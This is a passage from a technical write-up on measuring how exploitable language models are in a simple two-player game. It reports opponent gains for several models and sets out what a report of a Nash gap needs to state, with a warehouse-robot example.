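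With $k = 8$, the models reasoned before answering and chose Top in at least 95% of replies. If Row plays Top 99% of the time, Column earns $1.99u$ by always playing Right, 33% more than the $1.5u$ it earns in equilibrium.

Foster randomly split the model's replies to each prompt into two halves. He used one half to choose the opponent's best action and the other to score it, which avoids the selection error described above. The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game. In the second and third columns, the models could request random numbers.

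| Model | Gain without random numbers | Gain with random numbers | Upper limit with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 | 16.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 | 15.5 |

Work of this kind rarely reports the quantity in the last column. An opponent with two actions has only two candidate best responses, so the only uncertainty is how often the model picks each action, which a confidence bound can cover. For Haiku and Luna, the measured gains with random numbers are not distinguishable from zero, but the data are still consistent with gains of 14% and 18%. Foster collected only ten replies per prompt from these models, compared with 40 from the first three.

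The gain also depends on what the opponent knows. With $k = 2$, Gemma as Row picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had balanced the order of the actions, so Gemma played Top half the time, as in equilibrium. An opponent who knows only that frequency gains nothing, but one who knows the order in each prompt wins every time and earns 33% more than in equilibrium.

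These figures describe how exploitable each model is on its own. Computing the Nash gap of two models playing each other would also require each model's payoff in that match.

### What a report of a gap should state

A reader can interpret a measured gap only if the report includes the following:

- The formula: the largest gain, the sum, or the sum divided by the number of players, along with the range of possible returns.
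- The starting states, and whether the gap is an average over them or the worst case.
- Each agent's value under the joint policy, its exploiter's value, and the difference. From these, readers can compute whichever measure they need.
- The budget for best responses: the training method, the number of exploiters per agent, their starting points, what they could observe, and their training computation as a share of what the frozen policies used. The search budget of the frozen policies belongs here too.
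- The best gain found at several points during the exploiters' training, which shows whether the estimate had stopped rising.
- Confidence intervals from episodes that played no part in training or choosing the exploiters, with a correction for the number of values.

A report on three warehouse robots with returns between 0 and 1 might give gains of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.02, each accurate to within 0.02 at a joint confidence of 95%. This takes four batches of about 27,400 episodes. It might also record that the evaluator trained five exploiters per robot, each with 10% of the computation used to train the team, and that the second robot's best gain was 0.06 after a quarter of that computation, 0.09 after half and 0.11 at the end. The Nash gap is then at least 0.09. The second robot's gain was still rising when training stopped, so a longer run would probably find a larger gain.
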